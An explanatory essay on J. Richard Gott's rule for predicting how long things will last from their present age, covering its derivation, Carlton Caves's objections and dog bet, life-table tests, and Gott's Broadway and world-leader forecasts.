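# Objections to Gott's rule for predicting how long things last

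## Gott's rule and the Berlin Wall

Gott's rule is a formula for predicting how much longer something will last when only its age is known. Something of age *t* lasts at least a further *z* with probability *t*/(*t* + *z*), so it has an even chance of doubling its age. J. Richard Gott III, an astrophysicist at Princeton University, published the rule in *Nature* on 27 May 1993 and used it to estimate how long the human species will survive. The science writer Timothy Ferris introduced it to readers of *The New Yorker* in *How to Predict Everything* (1999). Physicists and philosophers have disputed the rule from the start. They disagree about how much age alone can reveal, and about whether and when a forecaster may rely on the rule.

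### A holiday in 1969

Gott thought of the rule at the Berlin Wall, which he visited on holiday in the summer of 1969, after a degree at Harvard and before graduate work at Princeton. The Wall was then eight years old. In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) recalls wondering how long it would stand. He had no special knowledge of relations between East and West, so he had little to go on except its age. He was there because he "just happened to have a holiday", not to watch the Wall go up or come down, so he reasoned that his visit fell at some random moment in its existence.

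A random moment has a 50 per cent chance of falling in the middle half of the Wall's existence, however long that existence is. At the start of that half, a quarter of the Wall's life has passed, so its future is three times as long as its past. At the end, three quarters have passed, so its future is a third as long as its past. The Wall was eight years old, so Gott told a friend that it had a 50 per cent chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later, in November 1989.

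One correct forecast made with 50% confidence is weak evidence for a method, and Gott published the method only after the Wall had fallen. The forecast also succeeded fairly narrowly. The Wall stood for 28 years, so the same reasoning would have worked for anyone who visited during the middle half of its life, when it was between seven and 21 years old. A tourist who visited in 1967, when the Wall was six, would have predicted that it would last between two and 18 more years, but it lasted another 22. The forecast's success matters less than its reasoning, which does not depend on the Wall.

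### The delta-t argument

Gott calls his reasoning the *delta-t argument*. Its premise extends the Copernican principle, the supposition that one's own location is unlikely to be special, which astronomers generalised from Copernicus's removal of the Earth from the centre of the universe in the sixteenth century. Gott's favourite illustration is Edwin Hubble's discovery that roughly equal numbers of galaxies are receding from us in every direction. Cosmologists concluded that observers in every galaxy would see the same thing, rather than that our galaxy is at the centre of a great explosion. For Gott the principle works because there are few special places and many ordinary ones, so an observer is probably in an ordinary one. He holds that the same is true of moments. The *temporal Copernican principle* is the premise that nothing is special about the time at which one observes something.

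If a thing has present age *t* and future duration *z*, its total duration is *T* = *t* + *z*. If the moment of observation falls at random within that lifetime, the elapsed fraction *t*/*T* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The chance that this fraction is at most *x* is therefore *x*, so the chance that it is at most 0.25, for example, is 25 per cent.

Now ask how likely it is that the future will be at least *Y* times as long as the past, that is, that *z* ≥ *Yt*. Adding *t* to both sides gives *T* ≥ (1 + *Y*)*t*, and rearranging gives *t*/*T* ≤ 1/(1 + *Y*). The elapsed fraction satisfies that condition with probability 1/(1 + *Y*). Hence

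P(*z* ≥ *Yt*) = 1/(1 + *Y*).

The probability of doubling in age (*Y* = 1) is one half, and for *Y* = 9 it is one in ten. Replacing *Y* with *z*/*t* turns the formula into *t*/(*t* + *z*).

In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, the philosophers Monton and Kierland (2006) give the general formula for a range with a lower and an upper limit: the future duration lies between *a* and *b* times the present age with probability 1/(*a* + 1) − 1/(*b* + 1). In the *Nature* paper Gott moved from the 50 per cent of his Berlin forecast to 95 per cent, the usual scientific standard. The 95 per cent range leaves out the first and the last 2.5 per cent of the lifetime, or one fortieth at each end. An observer one fortieth of the way through has 39 fortieths still to come, and an observer 39 fortieths of the way through has one. The future duration therefore has a 95 per cent chance of lying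 between 1/39 and 39 times the present age, and the formula gives the same probability: 39/40 − 1/40 = 0.95.

The physicist Carlton Caves, one of the rule's sternest critics, gives its limits on future duration for any confidence level *f* in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000). They are (1 − *f*)/(1 + *f*) and (1 + *f*)/(1 − *f*) times the present age. For the Wall in 1969, the limits are as follows.

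| Confidence | Limits as multiples of present age | Further years for the Wall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1/3 to 3 | 2⅔ to 24 years |
| 80% | 1/9 to 9 | 11 months to 72 years |
| 90% | 1/19 to 19 | 5 months to 152 years |
| 95% | 1/39 to 39 | 2½ months to 312 years |

The ranges widen quickly, and a forecast of two and a half months to three centuries would have been of little use for planning. The argument's strength is that it holds for every possible lifetime. If observers arrive evenly throughout an object's existence and each announces Gott's 95 per cent range, 95 per cent of them will be right, whether the object lasts a week or a million years, and none of them needs to know its lifetime. Gott has made this point by inviting his critics to "take a poll of all observers".

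Gott defines a thing's lifetime as ending when it ceases to exist or when nobody is left to observe it, whichever happens sooner. His forecast for Stonehenge is therefore about how long it will both stand and have visitors.

### From the Wall to the human species

Gott put the age of *Homo sapiens* at 200,000 years. His rule therefore gives a 95 per cent probability that our species will last another 5,100 years or so (a thirty-ninth of its age) to 7.8 million years (39 times its age). If the species is instead about 300,000 years old, as Discover magazine reports, the range becomes 7,700 to 11.7 million years.

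Gott's figures give our species a total duration, past and future, of between 205,000 and 8 million years. He points out that this range fits other species well. *Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million years, the Neanderthals lasted 300,000, and mammal species last 2 million years on average. The top of the range is 39 times the bottom, so many durations would fit it. This makes the match less striking than it first seems, even though the rule uses no facts about mammals.

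Gott's practical concern was space travel. He argued that a species confined to one planet faces the same dangers that have ended other species, and that colonies elsewhere would improve its chances of survival. The human spaceflight programme was 32 years old in 1993, and the rule predicted that it would last between 10 months and 1,248 years more, a short time compared with the 200,000 years our species has existed. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), Gott gave the programme, by then 45 years old, an even chance of lasting another 45, and urged governments to establish a self-supporting colony on Mars within that time.

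The spaceflight forecast also shows that both limits of the rule's range rise with each year the programme survives. In *J. Richard Gott III*, an interview for the American broadcaster PBS, Gott used an age of 37 years and calculated a remaining lifetime of 11 months to 1,443 years. In 2026, 65 years after the first human flight, the same calculation gives about 20 months to 2,535 years.

Gott has applied the rule very widely. The list compiled by Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, includes Christianity, the Soviet Union, the Third Reich, the Great Wall of China, Oxford University, General Motors, Microsoft, the internet, the New York Stock Exchange and the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows that were running on the day the *Nature* paper appeared. Some of the ages and the ranges that follow from them are these:

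| Thing | Present age at the time | 95% range for future duration |
|---|---|---|
| Stonehenge, 1969 | 3,868 years | 99 to 151,000 years |
| *Nature*, 1993 | 123 years | 3.15 to 4,800 years |
| Canada, 1993 | 126 years | 3 to 4,914 years |
| Gott himself, 1993 | 46.3 years | 1.2 to 1,806 years |

The last row looks absurd, but Gott does not claim that the rule is the best way to forecast a human life. He wrote in 1997 that anyone can do better with statistics on the life spans of people who have died. He recommends the rule for things with no actuarial record, meaning no data on how long others of their kind have lasted. His chief example is the human race, since "we know only one human race". He also warns against using it at a friend's wedding, because the guests have come specifically to see the marriage begin. Monton and Kierland take these restrictions seriously and read the delta-t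 argument as a method to use only when a forecaster has no evidence about lifespans.

### Priors, posteriors and the doomsday argument

Critics and defenders of Gott's rule often argue in terms of Bayesian probability, which treats a probability as a degree of expectation that changes as evidence comes in. The *prior* consists of the probabilities someone gives to the possible total durations before learning something's present age. The *posterior* consists of those probabilities updated to account for that age.

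Gott illustrates prior and posterior probability with a pair of urns, an example adapted from the philosopher John Leslie. One urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10, the other balls numbered 1 to 1,000. You pick an urn at random, so the prior probability that you have the small one is 50 per cent. You then draw a ball at random, and it is number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is 1 in 10 from the small urn and 1 in 1,000 from the large one, so the draw favours the small urn by 100 to 1. The posterior probability that you have the small urn is about 99 per cent. In Gott's problem, the number of balls corresponds to the total duration and the number on the ball to the present age, and a low number is evidence for a short total duration.

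The result depends heavily on the prior. If the large urn had started out 99 times likelier than the small one, the same ball would have left the odds almost exactly even. Gott's 1993 derivation has no explicit prior. Monton and Kierland show that a Bayesian can reproduce his results by starting from one particular prior, which is the same for every forecaster and every object.

This separates Gott's rule from the doomsday argument of John Leslie and the physicist Brandon Carter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, credits Carter with the idea and Leslie with the first clear statement of it in print, in 1989. The Carter–Leslie argument starts from the reader's own prior about how many humans there will ever be, and treats the reader's place in the order of human births like the number on the ball. In Bostrom's example, someone gives a 5 per cent chance to a total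 of 200 billion humans and a 95 per cent chance to a total of 200 trillion. On Bostrom's count, about 60 billion people have been born so far, and taking that into account raises the 5 per cent to about 98. The argument always makes an earlier end more likely, but how likely depends on the prior. Gott's rule doesn't use a personal prior, so, as Monton and Kierland observe, it can make a pessimist more hopeful. A person who sees almost no chance of our species reaching an age of one million years will find that the rule puts that chance at 200,000 in 1,000,000, or one in five.

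### Survival functions and hazard rates

The *survival function* gives the probability that a thing lasts beyond a given time. Mammal species last 2 million years on average. If extinction is equally likely in every year of a species' existence, as Gott supposes, about 61 per cent of species last beyond one million years, 37 per cent beyond two million and 8 per cent beyond five million.

The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a thing ends, given that it has lasted so far. For these mammals it is one in 2 million per year, whatever the species' age. Gott calculated that if humans are a typical mammal species, they have a 95 per cent chance of lasting between 50,000 and 7.4 million more years.

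Under Gott's rule, the hazard rate is one divided by the present age, so it falls as the thing gets older. A wall aged eight has a hazard rate of 12.5 per cent a year, and a wall aged eighty has one of 1.25 per cent. The rate falls even if the wall gets no stronger, because each year it survives gives a forecaster who has no idea how long walls last more reason to think it is a durable one. For a species 200,000 years old, the rule implies a hazard rate of one in 200,000 per year, ten times the mammal rate. The two rates become equal only at an age of 2 million years. This is why the upper limits of the two forecasts for humanity nearly agree, at 7.8 million years under Gott's rule and 7.4 million under the mammal rate, while Gott's lower limit of 5,100 years is a tenth of the mammal limit of 50,000.

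Since 1993, people have argued about whether the rule still holds once typical lifespans are known, how much its successful forecasts prove, and what prior it assumes. They have also disagreed about when a moment of observation counts as random, and about what to count and from which starting date. Another dispute is whether a rule about how long things last can also estimate the wait for something that has never happened, such as the creation of artificial general intelligence.

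## Six old dogs: when typical lifespans are known

Carlton Caves read Ferris's article in the summer of 1999. The forecast for the human species bothered him less than the idea that one formula could apply to everything, whatever else a forecaster knew. Caves advises his students to test a solution on cases where they already know the answer. He chose dogs to test Gott's rule because their typical lifespan is familiar, and short enough for both parties to a bet to see it settled.

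In the autumn of 1999, Caves twice emailed the staff and graduate students of his physics department to ask about their pets. From the replies he compiled a list of 24 dogs, with each one's name, breed, date of birth and owner, and in December he put a notarised copy in his personnel file. Gott's rule gives every dog an even chance of reaching twice its present age. Six of the dogs were over ten, and Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of them that it would not live to twice the age it had on 3 December 1999. He offered odds of 2:1, so Gott would win $2,000 for each dog that reached that age and lose $1,000 for each that did not.

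Under Gott's rule, each bet gave him an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $1,000. That is an average gain of $500, so the six bets together were worth $3,000 to him. Caves gave this figure as $6,000 in his first paper and corrected it in his second. Gott would have lost money overall only if fewer than two of the six dogs doubled their age, and under his rule the chance of that was 7 in 64, or about 11 per cent.

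Gott refused, saying "I don't do bets." Caves contacted the owners again in May and June 2008 and learned that all six dogs had died, so he would have won $6,000. If each dog had had an even chance, all six would have failed only one time in 64.

### What a life table gives

For a much larger sample than six dogs, Teng, Brodbelt and colleagues (2022), in *Life tables of annual life expectancy and mortality for companion dogs*, used the veterinary records of 30,563 British dogs that died between 2016 and mid-2020 to count how many were still alive at each birthday. Dividing the number alive at twice a given age by the number alive at that age gives the true chance that a dog of that age will live to twice that age. Gott's rule always puts this chance at 50 per cent.

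| Present age | Dogs alive at that age | Dogs alive at twice that age | Share that doubled their age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30,049 | 29,568 | 98% |
| 3 years | 29,086 | 27,361 | 94% |
| 6 years | 27,361 | 14,919 | 55% |
| 8 years | 25,215 | 2,114 | 8% |
| 10 years | 21,220 | 23 | 0.1% |

Gott's rule predicts far too little remaining life for puppies and far too much for old dogs. It is nearly right for six-year-old dogs, since six is about half of a typical dog's life. Caves could have bet just as profitably that the youngest dogs on his list would live to double their age.

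One weakness of the British table is that it includes only dogs that died during the study. Montoya, Morrison and colleagues (2023), in *Life expectancy tables for dogs and cats derived from clinical data*, criticise earlier tables built from pet-cemetery records for leaving out animals that are still alive. Their own American figures, which include living dogs, put life expectancy at birth at 12.7 years, compared with 11.2 in the British table. That difference is too small to raise a chance of one in 900 to one in two.

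### A dog of unknown age

The dogs' deaths do not show that Gott made an arithmetic mistake. Caves's main result is that the delta-t argument is correct for a thing whose age nobody has looked up, but stops applying once somebody does. He set this out in algebra in 2000 and mostly in diagrams in 2008.

Suppose every dog lives exactly 12 years and dogs are born at a steady rate. If you meet a dog and have no idea how old it is, it is equally likely to be at any point in its 12 years. It therefore has an even chance of being under six, and so of having more life ahead of it than behind it. It also has a one in ten chance of being younger than about 14 months, and so of having at least nine times its present age still to live. Gott's rule gives the same probabilities.

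Then the owner tells you that the dog is eight, so it has four years left. Gott's rule still gives it a 50% chance of reaching 16 and a 20% chance of reaching 40. If the owner had said four, you would have been certain that the dog would reach eight, but the rule would have given it only a 50% chance.

So it is true both that half of all dogs will double their present age and that no eight-year-old will. The 50 per cent is an average over dogs that are certain to double their age and dogs that are certain not to, and you can tell from a dog's age which group it is in. This also limits Gott's suggestion to poll all observers. If every owner predicted that their dog had at least as much life ahead as behind, half would be right, as Gott says, but they would all be owners of dogs under six. The overall success rate is no help to the owner of an eight-year-old, whose prediction would be wrong.

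Caves gives another version in which terrorists lock you in a room, tell you that poison gas will enter 30 minutes after they start a timer, and drug you. You wake to find that the timer has been running for 20 minutes. Gott's rule gives an even chance of at least 20 more minutes, and a 95 per cent range that extends to 13 hours, but you know you have 10 minutes left. If the timer had no display, you would be right to think you were equally likely to be at any point in the 30 minutes.

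### The general formula

Dogs differ in how long they live, so the argument uses a survival function for dogs, *S*(*t*). This function represents everything a forecaster believes about dogs' lifespans before meeting a particular dog, so it carries the same information as the prior. Caves then states the temporal Copernican principle as the assumption that the dog is equally likely to have been born at any moment and that its lifespan does not depend on when it was born.

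Long-lived dogs are easier to meet. A dog that lives 12 years is around for twice as long as one that lives six, so if equal numbers of each are born, two thirds of the dogs alive at any moment are of the long-lived kind. Whatever a dog's lifespan, though, you are equally likely to meet it at any point along the way. The chance that its future is at least *Y* times its past is therefore 1/(1 + *Y*) among the six-year dogs, the same among the 12-year dogs, and the same in any mixture of the two. Hence, for a thing known to be in progress but of unknown age,

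P(*z* ≥ *Yt* | in progress) = 1/(1 + *Y*).

The survival function does not appear, so this holds for dogs, walls and empires alike.

Now suppose you learn that the dog is five. Twelve-year dogs are twice as common among the living, but any one of them is only half as likely as a six-year dog to be in its fifth year when you meet it, because its life has twice as many years in it. The two effects cancel exactly. The odds between the two lifespans go back to even, which is what they were before you met the dog. Learning the age has had only one effect, which is to rule out lifespans shorter than five years. The forecast is the prior with those durations removed, scaled up so that what remains adds to 1:

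P(*z* ≥ *Yt* | age *t*) = *S*((1 + *Y*)*t*)/*S*(*t*).

The last column of the life table gives the value of this formula when *Y* = 1. For the ten-year-olds it is *S*(20)/*S*(10), or 23 divided by 21,220.

The two formulas are consistent. In a steady population, the number of dogs of age *t* is proportional to *S*(*t*), the fraction that survive to that age. If you average the chance of doubling over all living dogs, the *S*(*t*) in the denominator cancels, and the average is the area under *S*(2*t*) divided by the area under *S*(*t*). The curve *S*(2*t*) is *S*(*t*) squeezed to half its width, so the average is one half for any survival function. The British dogs' chances of doubling range from 98 per cent to almost nothing, but they average 50 per cent when each age from birth upwards is weighted by the number of dogs alive at that age.

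### What the Copernican premise leaves open

Gott's forecasts all start from a known age. In 1969, he knew that the Berlin Wall was eight years old. Caves finds nothing wrong with the opening steps of Gott's reasoning, provided that Gott did not know when the Wall went up. But Gott did know, so Caves argues that he was at a special time, eight years after the Wall was built. According to Caves, Gott should have started with his prior beliefs about how long the Wall might last and ruled out lifespans of up to eight years.

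The temporal Copernican principle therefore puts no constraint on the prior. Any set of beliefs about lifespans, however strange, satisfies the principle if we imagine copies of the thing starting at every possible moment. So the principle cannot favour one prior over another, and once the age is known, the prior determines the forecast.

Radioactive decay and similar processes are clear examples, because physicists know their survival functions. Caves considers an atom in an excited state that lasts 20 minutes on average. The hazard rate is constant, so an atom that has been excited for 15 minutes has a 5 per cent chance of lasting another hour, the same as one excited a second ago. Gott's rule gives 20 per cent because it treats the 15 minutes as evidence of durability. When the hazard rate rises with age, as it does for dogs after their first few years, greater age means less time left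 on average.

The second formula agrees with Gott's rule at every age only if *S*(*t*) halves each time *t* doubles. This condition is a definite claim about how long things of a certain kind last, and it holds only for kinds with no typical lifespan. Caves accepts the rule for such things and calls it the "best bet" when a forecaster cannot identify any timescale, but he rejects its usual Bayesian derivation.

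Caves's criticism is also limited, because his formula turns a prior into a forecast but the forecaster must supply the prior. That is easy for dogs, atoms and timers. For the Berlin Wall in 1969, Caves says only that Gott should have used his prior expectations, "whatever those were", but there was no life table for fortified borders between hostile states. Gott's defence rests on cases like this.

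### "A random dog"

Gott explained in February 2000 why he had refused the bet. According to Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000), he thought it was biased against him, because the rule works for a dog picked at random from the list. He expected his 95 per cent range to be right for about 95 per cent of the 24 dogs once all of them had died. Glanz's *New York Times* essay, *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything* (2000), reports the same answer, that the formula would hold for the 24 dogs but Caves had chosen his six unfairly.

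Caves told Physics World that someone who will not bet on a forecast does not believe it, and that Gott had therefore conceded that the rule is not universal. The refusal alone proves little, since plenty of people never bet, but Gott's reason matters more because it concerned how the dogs were chosen. A dog picked at random from a list, without regard to its age, is a dog of unknown age, and Caves fully agrees that the rule holds in that case. By then the two physicists would have predicted the same result for any test, with about half of a large random sample doubling their age and none of the old dogs doing so.

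Caves replies that nobody would have paid attention to a rule about things of unknown age, because it makes no specific predictions. Gott became famous for forecasts about individual things whose ages he knew, such as *Nature*, the Soviet Union and the human species. He did not pick the human species at random from a list without knowing its age. In Caves's view, Gott makes forecasts about things of known age but wants to bet only on dogs of unknown age. Gott still made forecasts of this kind after the bet, including one in 2007 for a human spaceflight programme that he knew to be 45 years old.

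The complaint about selection has some merit, however. Caves picked those six dogs because he knew that ten is old for a dog. A visitor from another planet, told only that a certain animal was ten years old, would not know this, and the rule was meant for someone in that position. Yet even the visitor would learn a good deal from the full list of dogs' ages. If the numbers fall quickly above ten, that suggests few dogs live much longer, because in a steady population the number of dogs at each age is proportional to the fraction that live to that age.

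Statisticians use this method routinely. Crooked Timber's *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans* (2007) gives the example of labour economists who estimate how long spells of unemployment last by asking unemployed people how long they have been out of work. The method needs a large sample and some assumption about the rate at which people lose their jobs. With both, statisticians can use the premise of a random moment to estimate total durations from a list of present ages, but a single object provides no such list.

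Gott's rule would also have easily passed the test he preferred. For a ten-year-old dog, his 95 per cent range for the time remaining runs from three months to 390 years. In the British life table, about 13 per cent of ten-year-olds die before they turn 11, so roughly 3 per cent die in the first three months, and the range is right for the other 97 per cent. Gott could therefore have expected to win a bet on it. The rule's mistake is to spread probability within that range so that a ten-year-old dog has an even chance of living past 20, and Caves bet against that prediction.

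### "Only where there are no data"

Gott's other defence is that he never meant the rule for dogs. He told Glanz that it is "extremely useful" when a forecaster's prior information is weak, as it is in predicting how long intelligent species last. This restriction predates the bet. In 1997, two years before Caves offered it, Gott advised using life-span statistics to predict a person's own lifetime. Monton and Kierland trace the restriction back further, to the 1993 paper, where Gott called his forecast for humanity arguably the best available without data on other intelligent species. They also cite his 1994 reply to critics in *Nature*, where he accepted that present age is irrelevant for a particle with a known decay rate.

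Monton and Kierland therefore find Caves's reading uncharitable. They give the example of a colleague who is teaching a class. Anyone who knows the timetable knows when the class will end, and would be silly to give it an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. They take this to show that the rule has limits, which Gott already recognised.

Caves replies that these cautions do little to restrain Gott, who has applied the rule to a long list of things. In the 1997 article, shortly before giving that advice, Gott invites readers to forecast the future of their current relationship, their employer and their country. He does this even though marriages and companies end all the time and official records of both are plentiful. Monton and Kierland are right about the principle Gott stated, but Caves is right about how he applied the rule.

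### How much the restriction leaves

If the rule applies only where there is no evidence about lifespans, the dogs are not a counterexample to it. How well this restriction answers the objection depends on how often forecasters have no such evidence.

Ordinary people seem to know a surprising amount about how long things typically last or how large they get. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) gave undergraduates a single number, such as a man's age, a film's takings so far or the time a cake had been in the oven, and asked them to predict the total. They then used real records to work out the best forecast for each kind of thing, and found that the right method varied. Human lifespans cluster around 75, so the best guess for a man well short of that age is about 75, whether he is 18 or 51. Film takings have no typical size, and the best guess is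 always about one and a half times the takings so far. For time served in the US House of Representatives, the best guess is the time served so far plus a constant.

The students' answers for lifespans, films, poems and terms in Congress were indistinguishable from the best forecasts, and did not fit the single prior that Gott uses for everything. Their guesses about the reigns of pharaohs took the right general form but ran slightly high, because they overestimated how long a typical pharaoh ruled. Gott's habit of multiplying the present age is thus a sound one for some things, such as films, but it takes records of films to show that the multiple is one and a half and not two. (Griffiths and Tenenbaum's calculation leaves out the extra weight that Caves gives to longer durations, so his forecasts would run longer. In both approaches the known distribution decides the method.)

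Even a crude idea of a timescale can change a forecast a great deal. Caves shows this for the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. He supposes that a well-established periodical faces a constant hazard rate of one in 60 per year, roughly a human lifetime, since its editors and readers turn over on that scale. Many people would think this too harsh on a journal with such a long record. So he also tries a compromise in which the hazard rate falls with age, but more slowly than Gott's rule requires. The general form is

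hazard rate = (1/*t*)(*t*/60)^β.

Setting β to 0 gives Gott's rule, setting it to 1 gives the constant rate, and the compromise sets it to ½.

| *Nature* continues after 1993 for more than | Gott's rule | Compromise | Constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 years | 50% | 31% | 13% |
| 492 years | 20% | 2.9% | 0.03% |
| 1,107 years | 10% | 0.2% | about 1 in 100 million |

Caves does not defend the figure of 60 years, and the journal's record so far cannot confirm it. The chance of *Nature* surviving from 1993 to 2026 was 79 per cent under Gott's rule, 70 per cent under the compromise and 58 per cent under the constant rate, so its survival barely distinguishes them. The forecasts in the lower rows differ more. Over one further lifetime the compromise and Gott's rule differ by less than a factor of two, but over a thousand years they differ by a factor of about 50. The compromise differs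 from Gott's rule only by including a vague belief that human institutions change on the scale of a human life. A forecaster who holds any such belief should not use the rule for the distant future, even if it is a rough guide to the near future.

Crooked Timber concludes, more harshly, that a rule restricted to cases with no information adds almost nothing, because even limited prior information dominates the forecast when data are scarce. The philosopher Elliott Sober makes a different objection. In a passage that Monton and Kierland quote, he tells a biologist with no data on how long species last that "you should go out and get some". Monton and Kierland think this unhelpful, because some evidence is out of reach and a forecaster may need an answer before the evidence comes in. That is a fair reply, but it makes the rule a stopgap until someone looks into the matter.

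The human species is the case that matters most to Gott, but it is hard to tell whether it meets his restriction. He treats humanity as a case without data, yet he also points out that his forecast agrees with how long other mammal species have lasted. If those figures are evidence about us, then under his own restriction he should use them, and the lower limit of the forecast becomes ten times higher. If they are not, humans must differ from other mammals in some way that affects how long a species lasts. The obvious differences are technological, and Caves notes that people fear technology will change the world faster than we can adapt, but also hope it will let us control our environment or leave the Earth. Anyone who rejects the mammal figures for such reasons already has beliefs about what might end the species and how soon, and so is not in the state of ignorance for which Gott recommends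 the rule.

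## Broadway shows and world leaders: what successful predictions can show

Gott ran two large tests of his rule, one on Broadway shows and one on world leaders. Both started on 27 May 1993, the day his paper appeared in *Nature*, and his 95 per cent ranges were right about as often as he had promised. Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* lists the Broadway test and his Berlin Wall prediction as part of a "track record of successful predictions". In *The Lindy Effect*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2023) also credits Gott with "considerable success" on plays and leaders.

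### The two tests

Gott tested his rule on the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays and musicals listed in *The New Yorker*. He telephoned each theatre to ask when its show had opened, then calculated a 95 per cent range for how much longer it would run. By November 1997, he could report that 36 had closed, all within their ranges. Two years later, when the other eight were still running and had passed their lower limits, he told Ferris that he was "batting a thousand", baseball slang for succeeding every time.

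Forty shows had closed by 2007, again all within the predicted ranges, and Gott gave figures for several of them. The table adds one show from his 1997 article and *The Phantom of the Opera*, which was already playing in May 1993 and closed in April 2023, according to a fan archive's page, *Broadway*.

| Show | Age on 27 May 1993 | Further run | Further run as a multiple of age |
|---|---|---|---|
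| *Marisol* | 7 days | 10 days | 1.4 |
| *Kiss of the Spider Woman* | 24 days | 765 days | 32 |
| *Oleanna* | 226 days | 234 days | 1.0 |
| *The Will Rogers Follies* | 757 days | 101 days | 0.13 |
| *Miss Saigon* | 777 days | 2,803 days | 3.6 |
| *The Phantom of the Opera* | 1,948 days | 10,916 days | 5.6 |
| *Cats* | 3,885 days | 2,663 days | 0.69 |

A forecast succeeds if the future duration is between 1/39 and 39 times the past duration. The forecast for *Kiss of the Spider Woman* came closest to failing. The show was only 24 days old, so the upper limit on its remaining run was 936 days, and it would have passed that limit if it had run for another six months.

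By 2016, 42 shows had closed within their ranges and two were still open, according to a press article quoted in *Please remember to return your library books before then* (2017), a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter. Gott remarked that he could be wrong about both and still be right at least 95 per cent of the time. One of the two, *Phantom*, has since closed within its range, so at least 43 of the 44 forecasts have succeeded. If each forecast had a 95 per cent chance of success, all 44 would succeed about one time in ten.

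The test on world leaders was larger. Gott listed the 313 heads of state and heads of government of independent countries who were in power on 27 May 1993, and forecast how much longer each would stay in office. By July 2003 he could judge 312 of the forecasts, assuming that no one still in office would stay past the age of 100. He counted 295 as right and 17 as wrong, a success rate of 94.55 per cent. Ranges that are right 95 per cent of the time should fail for about 16 leaders in 312, so the result is almost exactly what he predicted.

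One strength of both tests is that Gott fixed the date beforehand and included every case on the list, so he could not leave out the failures. That makes them better evidence than single successes such as his prediction about the Berlin Wall. The mathematicians Peter Landsberg, Jeff Dewynne and Colin Please had another single success in 1993, when they predicted that Britain's Conservative government, then 14 years old, would last between 4.3 months and 546 years more. It lost power 3.6 years later.

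### Why a score near 95 per cent was likely

Gott knew how old the shows were, but he did not use their ages to choose them. Caves's algebra establishes that the rule holds for things chosen without regard to age, whatever their typical lifespans. Gott could therefore expect about 95 per cent of his predictions to be correct whether shows usually run for a week or a century, and whether old shows are more or less likely to close soon than new ones.

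The tests could still have failed if the date had been special. Suppose nearly all 44 shows had opened the week before. The rule would have given each of those shows at most 39 more weeks, and every hit would have run longer. This could have happened, because Broadway has an annual cycle of openings and closings, as Caves notes. The good score is therefore some evidence for the temporal Copernican principle, as applied to Broadway and to governments in May 1993. It does not show that a forecaster who knows a show's age should believe the rule's prediction for a show of that age.

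A simple model shows how far apart these two things can be. Suppose that shows close at a constant rate and run for 10 years on average. (Most real shows close much sooner, but ten makes the arithmetic easy.) As with Caves's excited atom, age then makes no difference, and a show of any age has a chance of e^(−*z*/10) of lasting at least *z* more years. Gott's range for a show of age *t* runs from *t*/39 to 39*t*, so it is right with probability

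e^(−*t*/390) − e^(−3.9*t*).

| Present age | Gott's 95% range | Chance that the range is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 years | 1 day to 3.9 years | 32% |
| 1 year | 9 days to 39 years | 98% |
| 10 years | 3 months to 390 years | 97% |
| 40 years | 1 year to 1,560 years | 90% |

For a show that opened five weeks ago, the range is wrong two times in three, because most such shows run for more than another 3.9 years. For a 40-year-old show, it is wrong one time in ten, because one show in ten closes within the next year and the rule gives that a very low probability for something so old.

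These failures barely affect the overall score because few shows are that young or that old. In a steady population, the number of shows of age *t* is proportional to e^(−*t*/10), so one show in 100 is under 0.1 years old and fewer than two in 100 are over 40. Weighted by the number of shows at each age, the first term of the formula averages 39/40 and the second averages 1/40. The difference is exactly 95 per cent and does not depend on the ten-year mean. The misses are still predictable, since 98 per cent of the shows that outlast their upper limits are less than a year old when the forecaster sees them.

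### The width of the range

The top of Gott's 95 per cent range is always 39 × 39, or 1,521, times the bottom. Caves objects that anyone could have had the same success without any analysis by writing down limits that far apart. His example is the journal *Nature*, but the objection also applies to the Broadway shows. A forecaster who ignored the shows' ages and gave every show a range from 9 days to 37½ years, also a factor of 1,521, would have been right about all seven in the table above. I chose those limits with hindsight, but they suggest that little of the score depends on age.

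Sober illustrates the complaint in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument* by comparing it to testing whether a coin is fair by checking that 100 tosses give between 1 and 99 heads. A fair coin would pass more than 99.99 per cent of the time, but so would a coin that lands heads nine times in ten.

The complaint about the range's width is a little unfair to the test on leaders. A range that was too wide would have been right for all 312 leaders, but Gott's was wrong for 17, close to the 5 per cent expected, so its width suits a sample of mixed ages. The complaint has more force against a single forecast, where a success is almost no evidence about the probabilities inside the range. Monton and Kierland point out that even the colleague's class would seem to confirm Gott's forecast, because the minutes left before the bell fall within the 95 per cent range.

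*Cats* is a real case of the same kind. On 30 November 1999, Caves checked that it was still running, after 6,263 days. He calculated that under the rule it had one chance in five of lasting another 68.6 years and one in ten of lasting another 154. He thought this ignored obvious timescales, since tastes change and a production replaces nearly all its staff over a decade or a generation. *Cats* closed 285 days after his check. Under the rule, the chance of it closing that soon was about 4 per cent, but the date still fell inside the 95 per cent range, which began at 161 days.

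### Sorting the cases by age

A stronger test would sort the cases by age and score each group separately. Gott concedes that the groups would differ. He calculated that his 95 per cent ranges would be right for 96 per cent of people alive in 1993, but less often for the very young and the very old. Under the rule, a one-year-old has only one chance in 40 of living past 40.

He nevertheless rules out such a test. He expected the range to fail for at most two of Caves's 24 dogs, the puppies Brandy and Koko, and wrote that nobody should apply the formula to only the youngest or oldest dogs because they are "special by definition". But a good overall score doesn't help the owner of a puppy or an old dog predict how long that dog will live.

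Sorting also shows which forecast to test. The next table divides the imaginary shows, with their ten-year mean, into four equal groups by age.

| Age group | Share inside Gott's 95% range | Share that double their age |
|---|---|---|
| Youngest quarter (under 2.9 years) | 90% | 87.5% |
| Second quarter (2.9 to 6.9 years) | 99% | 62.5% |
| Third quarter (6.9 to 13.9 years) | 97% | 37.5% |
| Oldest quarter (over 13.9 years) | 94% | 12.5% |
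| All shows | 95% | 50% |

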